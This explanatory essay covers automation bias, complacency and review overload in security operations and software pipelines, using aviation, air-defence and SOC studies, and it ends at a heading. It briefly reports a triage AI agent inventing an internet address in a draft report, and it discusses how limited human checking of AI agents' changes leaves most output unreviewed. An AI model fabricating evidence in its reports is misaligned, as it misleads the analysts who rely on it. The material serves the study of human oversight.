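# Automation bias and the loss of human understanding in automated security systems

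## What automated security systems do and what their operators need to know

Large organisations defend their computers with both software and people. The software records what happens on each machine, picks out events that look like attacks, and increasingly acts on them by deleting a file, installing a patch, or cutting a laptop off from the network. Some of the people work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and responds to them. Others write and install the software. An operator is anyone responsible for an automated system while it runs, such as a security analyst, an engineer on call at night, or a developer supervising an AI agent (a language model that has tools and carries out a task over many steps).

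Operators are accountable for what the software does, so they need to know what it is doing. How hard that is depends on their role in the process, and two examples show the usual roles.

### A suspicious file in a SOC

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment that starts a program. A sensor on her laptop records the new program and the internet addresses it contacts. A detection rule compares that record with known patterns of attack, finds a match and raises an alert. The alert goes to a central system that gathers records from the whole organisation and links related ones. So far, the only human contribution to the detection is the rule, which someone may have written years ago.

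The next step is triage, the sorting of alerts into those to investigate and those to close. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the usual ranks of analysts in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 works. Tier 1 analysts do the first sorting, Tier 2 analysts investigate what is left, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders and do the forensics. But in many of the designs they survey, a software filter removes alerts that are probably harmless before they reach Tier 1. If the filter removes the alert about the attachment, no analyst sees it. Otherwise, a Tier 1 analyst opens it and decides whether it needs investigation.

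The filter is needed because of the volume of events. According to practitioner reports in the survey, large companies record tens to hundreds of billions of them a day. In one large SOC, only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a real attack. If a filter is right 99% of the time about both attacks and harmless alerts, then from 10,000 alerts that include one real attack, it will almost certainly pass the real one, along with about a hundred false ones. In the one case in a hundred where it drops the real attack, the analyst's queue looks the same as on a day without an attack.

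If the analyst judges the program malicious, other software quarantines the file, isolates the laptop, and perhaps resets the employee's password. SOCs differ in how much of this the software does without waiting for a person. *Humans and Automation*, a review of research on SOCs, distinguishes the degree of automation (how many processes a SOC automates) from its level (how much autonomy each process has). At a low level, the software offers the analyst several possible responses. At a high level, it picks one and carries it out, though the analyst can stop it.

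"A human is involved" can mean either that the system needs a person's approval before it acts, or that it acts unless a supervisor says no. The difference shows when that person is tired or away from the desk. If an approver is missing, the work stops and somebody soon complains, but if a supervisor is missing, the work carries on as before.

### A software change in a pipeline

A pipeline is a chain of automated steps that builds, tests and installs software or configuration. Suppose a developer at a security company, or an AI agent working for her, fixes a bug in the laptop sensor itself. She submits the change, and a colleague reads and approves it. In many pipelines, no one makes any further decisions about the change after that.

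The pipeline then fetches components that other people wrote, combines them with the company's own code, runs the tests and signs the finished program with a cryptographic key so that customers' machines can confirm where it came from. A careful company sends the program to a small group of machines first and widens the release if they don't crash. An engineer may watch a dashboard during this stage and be able to halt the release, which is supervision in the sense above. After that, thousands of customers' machines download and install the program overnight. Nobody at the customer approves each update, because someone there has already switched on automatic updates.

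The colleague who approved the change read source code, but the customers received a finished program, and several automated steps lie between the two. A provenance record is meant to connect them by showing, in a form that can be verified, which source, tools and steps produced the software. Without one, it is difficult to rule out an unintended change, meaning a modification that no responsible person meant to make. Such a change may be an attacker's sabotage of a component or an innocent mistake in it, and both reach customers through the same steps.

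The pipeline updates the same employee laptops that the SOC monitors. An unfamiliar program that sets off an alert may be an update installed the night before, and an analyst who doesn't know about the update has no quick way to tell.

### Three parts of knowing a system

That analyst lacks system knowledge, which is an operator's knowledge of how one particular system normally behaves, what has changed in it recently and why. General expertise does not supply this, because someone can know a great deal about malware without knowing that this company changed its backup software on Tuesday.

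"Knowing what the system does" is too vague to measure, but an evaluator can break it down into questions for an operator and check the answers against the logs.

- State: what is the system doing now? Which laptops has it isolated, and which detection rules are off?
- Change: what is different from last week, and who or what made it different?
- Reason: why did it do that? Which rule or instruction led to the action, and under what conditions would it happen again?

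An operator can pass one of these tests and fail the next. A dashboard often shows the system's state but not the reason for it. Researchers have run similar tests, though on pilots.

### Automation surprises in the cockpit

In the 1980s airlines began to fly aircraft with a flight management system, a computer that could steer the plane along a route the pilots had typed in. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied crews of one such aircraft, the Boeing 757, at two US airlines over three years. The crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports that about 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the type still agreed that the automation surprised them, and that about 20% said there were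 features they did not understand.

Wiener used to say that pilots in automated cockpits kept asking three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods added a fourth, which was how the pilots had got into the current mode. A mode is a setting that determines what the computer controls and how it treats the pilot's inputs. The first, second and fourth questions concern the system's state, the reason for it, and the change that led to it. The third is a check on the others, since a pilot who knows the mode and the logic behind it can usually predict what the system will do next.

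Sarter and Woods asked Boeing 737 pilots to describe times when the flight computer had surprised them. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet on instructions from air traffic control but had not changed the cruising altitude of 31,000 feet they had entered in the computer earlier. The aircraft then flew past the point where it should have started its descent. By the time the pilots worked out why and started down, its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots, and the computer then made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. In 28 other reports, the computer had changed mode without a command from the pilot, sometimes to protect the aircraft from an unsafe speed. Only 135 of 887 pilots returned the survey, and those with a good story were presumably keener to reply, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of surprise than of how common they are.

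The two researchers then questioned 20 pilots, 14 of them experienced with that type of aircraft, during an hour-long simulated flight. Fewer than six had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. When asked how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 failed to mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which otherwise pushes the engine power back up. One of the four who got it right thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he skipped it, so anyone who scored only his actions would have wrongly concluded that he understood the system.

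Knowledge of why automation behaves as it does can also be tested on a larger scale. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% depending on the event, which suggests that a single score for "understanding the automation" would hide large differences in how well pilots understand particular events.

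*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) defines an automation surprise as a situation in which the crew is surprised by something the automation did or failed to do. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. An automatic response that isolates a server at three in the morning, under a rule that a departed colleague wrote, and leaves one line in a log would meet all three conditions.

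There are reasons to be cautious about applying this to security. Most of the breakdowns that Woods and Sarter describe had no serious consequences, because skilled crews caught them. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener expected the findings to hold in nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing, but he did not list computer security. Pilots mostly discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through an altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. Security analysts are probably worse off, because a detection rule that someone has switched off by mistake gives no such sign.

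### Bainbridge's argument

Researchers still start from Bainbridge's (1983) explanation of why competent people end up in this position. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, is about industrial plants, with some examples from aviation.

Her argument begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are monitoring whether the machine works properly and, when it does not, taking over or calling someone who can.

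Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they build this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

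Operators also need to understand the system's current state, which takes time. Operators who ran a process manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Bainbridge noted that people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm is broken. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so a person can't check its decisions in real time and can at best judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is not obvious that it is good enough to judge them. Bainbridge called this kind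 of monitoring "an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that the person monitoring the system must be skilled, because an unskilled person would not know what to look for. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the readings stay normal until the fault is beyond control.

This argument rests on scattered studies, and one part of it fits a SOC badly. Bainbridge's operators sat in front of a quiet panel, while SOC analysts get far too many alerts. She accepted that operators who handle frequent alarms all day get plenty of experience thinking about the process. By her reasoning, triaging alerts by hand should keep analysts in practice, even if they mostly close false alarms. Automated triage removes that work and moves the SOC closer to her quiet control room. She ended her discussion of training by suggesting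 that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training.

### Out of the loop

Operators who have stopped doing a task themselves do worse when they suddenly have to take it back, because they have lost some of their skill and most of their sense of the current situation. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. One response is to automate only partially. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored levels of control between fully manual and fully automatic, on the idea that an operator with something to do stays aware of what is going on. Partial automation has drawbacks too. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

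Operators of security systems can lose track of what those systems are doing in at least four ways, and the remedies differ. One is by checking them less. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows the aid's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence. Complacency is the related habit of checking a system less often than its real error rate warrants. The opposite error is disuse, which means ignoring or switching off an aid that would have helped, often after many false alarms.

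Operators who are willing to check the software's decisions may not have time if it makes more of them in an hour than they can read. Others may have the time but lack the ability because of deskilling, which is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it because a machine does the work. A pipeline can also change a system without showing anyone that it has done so, and then even an alert, expert analyst with plenty of time will be comparing what she sees with the system as it was before the change.

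## Why people stop checking an aid that is usually right

An analyst who misses an attack while using an automated aid might have missed it without one. To show automation bias, an experimenter therefore has to compare the mistakes of people who use the aid with those of people who do the same job without it. Psychologists were making this comparison in the 1990s, often in simulated cockpits.

### The founding experiments

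*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one such experiment with 80 students. Each did eight sessions of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on the screen while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button if a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half the students also had an aid that displayed the action to take at each such event.

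Skitka designed the aid to get 88 of 100 events right, give no message for six, and give a wrong instruction for the other six. She told the students that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no message (41%), while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but her mean works out to 59%.) Commission errors were more common. On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one.

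The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. But the aid alone was right 88 times, so adding a person improved the score by less than one event. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors, but got about five events wrong that it had got right. The score also counts every event equally, and a SOC can't treat a missed intrusion as equal to a slow response to a harmless alert.

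The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It alerted them to 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. So people can rely on an aid too much even while believing that it makes more mistakes than it does. The students who made more errors were also more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. This is only weak evidence about the cause, because it comes from a questionnaire that 39 students filled in afterwards.

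In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared the monitoring and also did multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. This suggests that a SOC shouldn't count two analysts using the same aid as two independent checks.

Professional pilots made these errors too, not just students taking part for course credit, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues (1998) had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only when they went back through the data, so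 it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking.

The pilots also tended to "remember" signs of a problem that had not been there, if they would have expected to see those signs. This matters when investigating a security incident, because an analyst can honestly report that she saw confirming evidence in the raw data when there was none.

### Where the attention goes

Skitka's students had to keep the joystick moving all the time, and it matters that they were busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do two tasks by hand while automation did a third, correcting abnormal engine readings. The participants had to notice when the automation failed to correct one. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those with constant reliability missed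 far more of the failures. But without the two manual tasks, people noticed the failures well even when the reliability was constant.

People could therefore have seen the failures, but they missed them because they were looking at something else. They looked away more when the automation's behaviour gave them no reason to check it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) built a general account on findings like these in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything, so she attends to the tasks that seem to need it. If the aid is right, not checking it does no harm and her other work goes better, which makes her a little more likely to skip the check again. Skipping it also seems harmless when the aid is wrong and she doesn't notice. The habit therefore grows during long stretches without a visible failure. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that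 it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove it.

People can also make mistakes when they look at the right evidence. Skitka distinguished two explanations for commission errors: people may act before they look at the other evidence, or they may look at it and give it too little weight. Parasuraman and Manzey's account allows for both, because a person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. So a SOC's record that an analyst opened the raw data behind an alert does not prove that she considered it.

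"Complacency" is an unkind word for checking a usually reliable aid less often. People in these experiments are usually busy with other tasks, and some of the attention they shifted from the aid to those tasks was better spent there. To call them complacent, we need to know how much checking the aid's error rate warrants.

### When skipping a check makes sense

*The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) treats the habit of not checking as a cognitive bias that SOCs should counteract in how they introduce automation and train analysts. But some of what looks like bias may be a sensible use of time, and a simple calculation separates the two.

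Let p be the chance, as the operator sees it, that the aid is wrong in the case in front of her. Let L be the loss if it is wrong and she doesn't notice, and c the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error, she should check when

p × L > c.

Suppose checking an alert takes five minutes and cleaning up after a missed attack takes 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. Then checking saves time on average only if p, the probability that a check catches an attack that would otherwise be missed, is greater than 5/2,400, or 1 in 480.

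She also needs to estimate p. A classic method is Laplace's rule of succession, which initially assumes that every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n correct answers and no wrong ones, the rule gives the chance of an error on the next case as 1/(n+2). The table applies this to the example.

| Correct answers so far | Estimated chance of an error | Expected loss from not checking |
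|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 200 minutes |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | about 24 minutes |
| 478 | 1 in 480 | 5 minutes |

After 478 correct answers, the expected loss from skipping a check is no greater than the effort of making one, so checking is no longer worthwhile. An analyst who handles 50 alerts a day would reach that point in about two working weeks. She would then stop checking even if she were neither lazy nor biased.

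The calculation is sensitive to its inputs, though, and she may get them wrong. If her checks find only half of the errors, each check is worth half as much, and she should stop after 238 correct answers. She spends the five minutes, but the company loses most of the 40 hours, so an analyst whose manager counts closed alerts has a reason to stop much earlier than the company would like. She may also set n too high, because it should include only answers that somebody has confirmed. Once she stops checking, she learns nothing more about the aid, but each day without a visible problem still feels like another correct answer.

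The case for checking is even weaker for alerts that a filter has already removed. The filter from the earlier example drops about 9,900 of its 10,000 alerts, and each dropped alert has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the real attack. At five minutes each, reading dropped alerts at random would be worthwhile only if missing an attack were worse than losing about 82,500 hours of work, or some 40 years of one person's time. By this rule, it is sensible for a SOC never to look at what its filter drops.

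### An attacker chooses the case

The estimate 1/(n+2) assumes that the next case comes from the same pool as the last n. That is reasonable for a gauge that fails at random, but not for files chosen by an attacker. If he can get the same security product, he can test versions of his program against it until one gets past, and then send that one. The chance that the aid is wrong about this file is close to 1. A long record of success doesn't change that, because the 478 correct answers were about files that nobody had adapted to fool the aid.

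The analyst can't tell which file that is, so arguably she should work with the average. Suppose one case in 10,000 comes from an attacker who has tested his file in this way. Then p is at least 1 in 10,000. At that rate, spending five minutes checking every case is worthwhile only if L is above 833 hours, so it still isn't worthwhile for a loss of 40 hours.

But the attacker also influences L. Once he has found a file that works, he will use it where he gains the most, which is often where it does the company the most damage. The aid's errors then fall on the most damaging incidents, and 40 hours, the loss from an ordinary incident, is too low a value for L. The value of p isn't fixed at one in 10,000 either. If attackers learn that analysts never check a certain kind of answer, they will send more of whatever produces it. Because p depends on the checking policy, an operator can't settle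 the policy by first estimating p. A patient attacker who controls the aid itself, for instance through its supplier, can let it be right 478 times before making it give a wrong answer.

This is an argument for making some unpredictable checks, even when the aid's record doesn't justify them. Nobody has time to check everything, though, so most of its output would still go unchecked.

Innocent changes cause a milder version of the same problem. If the vendor replaces the detection model overnight, the analyst should restart the count, at least in part, because the 478 correct answers came from the old one. But an analyst who doesn't know about the update has no reason to do so.

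### Experiments with AI suggestions

The aid in Skitka's experiment only matched instruments to instructions. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on how people treat suggestions they believe come from an AI. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that was correct "according to the AI", which the participant had to accept or reject. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven. Four of those seven had wrong suggestions, so someone who accepted everything would score 43%.

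The experiment varied three things at random. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and the other half saw three wrong ones. And half could win a bonus of 75 pence by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy.

People who had to supply the correct value when they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer of them. This fits the checking rule, except that the extra work came from disagreeing with the aid, not from checking it. SOCs often have the same imbalance, such as when closing an alert takes one click and escalating it takes a written report. The participants who had to supply a value accepted more wrong suggestions, which the paper's abstract presents as harmful, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and there was no difference once the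 researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had any clear effect. The second result is weak evidence against the idea that people learn to trust an aid from its record. Three cases are a short record, and no participant had an aid that was usually right, since the suggestions were wrong on either four or seven of the ten tables.

The participants' attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured with a survey a week earlier, was the best predictor of their performance. People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. However, only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their better results.

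The kind of error also made a large difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. They spent about 55 seconds on a table whether its suggestions were right or wrong. Many of them seem to have checked but not known enough to see the problem. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not say how many of the misses were due to automation bias.

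One way around this is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, does this. It counts a case as automation bias only if the participant's own estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, the AI's prediction was wrong, and the participant's estimate after seeing the prediction was also wrong. This excludes people who would have been wrong anyway.

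The same experiment also measures reliance, which is how far a person moves her estimate toward the AI's prediction after seeing it, divided by the distance between her first estimate and the prediction. If her first estimate was 20%, the AI's prediction was 40% and she settled on 35%, she moved 15 of the 20 points, so her reliance was 0.75.

The strict definition makes studies harder to compare because it measures automation bias as a share of all the assessments people made with the AI, including those where the AI was right. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the rate can't exceed 2%, even if people follow the AI every time. A low rate may therefore mean that people resisted bad advice, or just that they rarely received it.

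Checking a language model's answer can take much longer than five minutes. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants saw an answer from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and knew that such answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online to find the right answer themselves. If one answer in ten is wrong, a 20-minute check saves time on average only when an undetected error would waste more than 200 minutes. Errors on many everyday questions would waste less than that, so it would be reasonable to accept those answers without checking. A developer may carry this habit over to a question about the security of her code, where the loss from an error is much larger.

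### Do experts do it too?

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers, and there is evidence that this matters. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations to users. They count nine that found automation bias and four that did not. (The totals are approximate, because their list of nine includes one study twice and their breakdown of it adds up to ten.)

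Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn money by finishing many small tasks quickly. These workers did tasks unrelated to their lives, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more studies gave unfamiliar work to people with expert training. The remaining three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the literature comes from participants who had no reason to review the recommendations properly.

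If they are right, the founding experiments overstate the problem for SOCs, whose analysts are experts doing their own jobs. The review should lower confidence in any error rate measured on students. But it rests on only seven studies of experts doing realistic work, and the studies differ in more than their participants. For example, several of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is in front of them and may make anyone rely on the AI more.

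Two results above also do not fit well with the idea that people stop checking because they lack incentives. A bonus did not make the online workers more accurate, and imposed accountability did not make pilots perform better. Perhaps the 75 pence bonus was too small to matter. Or perhaps people check when they already care about the task, and outside pressure is a poor substitute. That would fit the result for pilots who felt accountable without being told to.

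Experts are not immune. Mosier's pilots were professionals doing a task close to their daily work. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate. Even an aid that gives no prediction when its confidence is low can mislead people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this approach reduced the harm overall but increased false negatives (problems the clinicians missed). They may have taken the lack of a prediction as an all-clear.

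Experiments may also understate the risk in SOCs. An experimenter with a few hours of an expert's time has to make the aid fail fairly often to have anything to measure, and the experiment with varying reliability suggests that frequent failures keep people watching. An analyst whose filter drops one real attack among a million harmless alerts gets no such reminders to check. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely on AI most when a case is ambiguous, and a competent attacker will try to look harmless, or at worst ambiguous.

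On present evidence, experts who know their task well are probably less prone to automation bias than students, but they still have it. It is hard to say how far this holds for security analysts. Malamas and Koutras note in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* that few studies of trust in automation come from security operations.

### Ignoring an aid that works

People can also rely too little on an aid, which is called disuse. Beck and colleagues recount earlier research which found that people who have seen an algorithm make an error become reluctant to use it, even if it outperforms humans overall. This is partly because people give more weight to an algorithm's failures than to its successes. Errors do not always have this effect, since three wrong suggestions at the start did not put off the participants in the emissions experiment. Participants in that experiment who were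 sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong suggestions, but they also rejected more of the correct ones.

In security, false alarms are the usual cause of disuse. The filter in the earlier example passes about a hundred false alerts for each real attack. An analyst who opens them in order will find that almost all of them are false, and she may start closing them unread.

By the checking rule, it would be a mistake for her to skip the alerts that the filter passed, although the same rule lets her skip the ones it dropped. Each alert it passed has a 1 in 101 chance of being real, and missing a real one means a loss of 40 hours. Opening an alert therefore saves about 24 minutes on average and takes five.

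It probably won't feel that way. If she estimates the chance of a real attack as 1/(n+2) after n false alarms in a row, her estimate falls to 1 in 480 after 478 of them, just as her fear of an error by the aid did. If one alert in 101 is real, a run that long has a probability of less than 1%. But people weigh recent experience by feel, and a hundred false alarms may be enough to discourage someone.

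A SOC can show its analysts fewer false alarms by making the filter stricter, but the filter will then also drop more real attacks. Analysts might have ignored the alerts for those attacks, but now they never see them.

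## When decisions arrive faster than people can check them

Even an operator who is willing to check everything needs enough time to do it. Suppose a company's AI agents and pipelines make 400 changes a day, and each takes 15 minutes to check properly. That time is realistic for security work, since *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that one SOC analyst needed about 15 minutes for an ordinary alert without AI help. Checking every change would take 100 hours a day. If each reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day, the company would need 17 reviewers.

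Suppose four reviewers receive 400 changes a day and have time to check 96 of them fully. If every change has to wait for a full check, the queue grows by 304 a day. After a five-day week, 1,520 changes are waiting, which is almost 16 days of work, and somebody will tell the reviewers to work faster. They could instead check 96 changes (24%) fully each day and let the rest through unread, or spend 3.6 minutes on each of the 400.

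If a full check finds 90% of bad changes, then fully checking a random 24% of all changes finds about 22% of the bad ones. Skimming every change is better only if a 3.6-minute look finds more than 22%. But skimming is also attractive for a reason unrelated to finding errors, because it gives every change an approval with a name on it. An auditor would see 400 approvals a day, whereas sampling would leave 304 changes that nobody had looked at.

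A growing number of changes can cancel the gain from faster checking. If a tool halved the time for a proper check, the four reviewers could cover 48% of the changes. But if AI agents then doubled the number of changes, the reviewers could again cover only 24%.

### Two missile systems

Air-defence crews have worked under this limit for decades, with much less time for each decision. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot system with the US Navy's AEGIS. Both find aircraft and missiles by radar and guide defensive missiles against them, and both give their crews similar choices. The crew can identify each radar track by hand, or let the system do it from the track's speed, position and answer to an electronic query that friendly aircraft should recognise. In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out the threats and a person decides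 whether to fire. In fully automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board found that the deaths followed from a series of failures, "some human and some machine".

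The system got the identification wrong, and the Board also found that its displays and software were badly suited to the mission. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that a crew has very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Critics said that the Army's training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War probably made it even harder for crews to doubt what they saw on the screen.

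Requiring human approval would not have been enough to prevent the deaths. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. One researcher whom Kahn and colleagues quote concluded that inadequately trained staff turn a semi-automatic system into a fully automatic one. The Army wanted speed because of ballistic missiles, but the people who died were in aircraft. A habit that made sense for the fastest targets may have carried over to slower ones.

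The Navy gave people more of the work. On an AEGIS ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may not be working properly.

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to the analysis that Kahn and colleagues cite, AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, had warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. So a crew with too little time can fail to take in a machine's correct reading, as well as approve its errors.

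This comparison shows that two organisations can give their staff very similar machines and still divide the work between people and machines differently, because they set different defaults and train people differently. It doesn't show which approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents, with no count of the engagements that went well. The 1991 manual was also written after the Vincennes accident, so the scepticism in it may partly be a lesson from that accident.

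Under the same manual, a crew that can't get the right reply from an aircraft and has no time to find out more must assume that the aircraft is an enemy. A SOC analyst at the end of a long queue of alerts will usually assume instead that an alert is harmless.

### What analysts did with an AI's drafts

That assumption is usually correct. Banstola and colleagues say that most of the alerts analysts work through are benign, and cite a 2022 interview study of SOC analysts titled *99% False Positives*. Analysts have difficulty finding time for the alerts that are not benign.

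In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday reviewed 48 articles on automation in SOCs and listed requirements for automated tools. Several of their requirements concern explanation. A tool should show why an alert is malicious, the reasons for its recommendations, and the options it rejected. It should also show its record over time and its confidence in the current case. This information would help an analyst judge a recommendation, but it also gives her more to read, and with 3.6 minutes for each case she may not read any of it.

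Analysts don't seem keen on checking a machine's proposals. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated, with little desire for anything in between. A SOC that automates the proposals and leaves the approvals to its analysts therefore gives them the arrangement they like least, though the survey doesn't show how well people perform under each arrangement.

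Banstola and colleagues studied what analysts do in practice. Two doctoral students worked as Tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC during 14 months of fieldwork and built an AI agent, the Companion, to help with triage. It looks up the addresses in an alert, identifies the device and person involved, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them. During the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it on real alerts.

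The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with what the analysts filed for 108 alerts. Six analysts took part, though three of them handled 100 of the alerts.

| What the analyst kept | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft text | 98 | 91% |
| The recommendation | 74 | 69% |
| The verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) | 72 | 67% |

The gap between the first row and the other two reflects well on the analysts, who often kept the evidence but made up their own minds about what it meant. For example, many of the alerts that the Companion marked as uncertain came from a kind of network tunnel that students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this and closed the alerts as harmless. One analyst also caught an invented internet address in a draft by asking the Companion where it had come from.

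Neither reuse nor disagreement can show whether analysts trust AI too much, although Banstola and colleagues think these observations ease that worry. If 90 of 100 drafts are right and analysts accept 91, they may have accepted all 90 good drafts and one bad one, catching nine of the ten errors, or 81 good drafts and all ten bad ones, catching none. The reuse rate is 91% in both cases. Telling them apart requires an independent check of which drafts were right. The researchers did not do this, and they acknowledge that the analysts, who had read the drafts, were not independent judges of accuracy.

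Analysts changed the Companion's verdict on 36 alerts, and the published counts imply that they lowered it on 34 of them. Lowering a verdict is also the quickest way to finish with an alert. The Companion called 38 alerts benign, and the same counts imply that the analysts agreed every time. All 38 may have been benign, as most alerts are. But if the Companion had missed an attack, it would be among those 38, and the counts wouldn't show whether the analysts had checked carefully or agreed because they were tired.

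The analysts were reluctant to use the Companion until it attached screenshots of its lookups. They used it on three alerts in the first four weeks and on almost half of the SOC's alerts in the last four weeks the researchers tracked. A screenshot is good evidence that the Companion did not invent a result, and an analyst can check it in seconds. But it doesn't show whether the Companion looked in the right places or drew the right conclusion, so it may make the whole report look more trustworthy than it is.

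The time savings are ambiguous for the same reason. The analyst who estimated 15 minutes for an ordinary alert took a median of 7.6 minutes with the Companion. Nothing was lost if the saved minutes had been spent copying addresses between browser tabs, but if some had been spent thinking about the alert, the SOC is getting through its queue faster partly by checking less. The analysts also chose which alerts to give to the Companion, and may have picked the easy ones.

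### Giving people work with a hidden error

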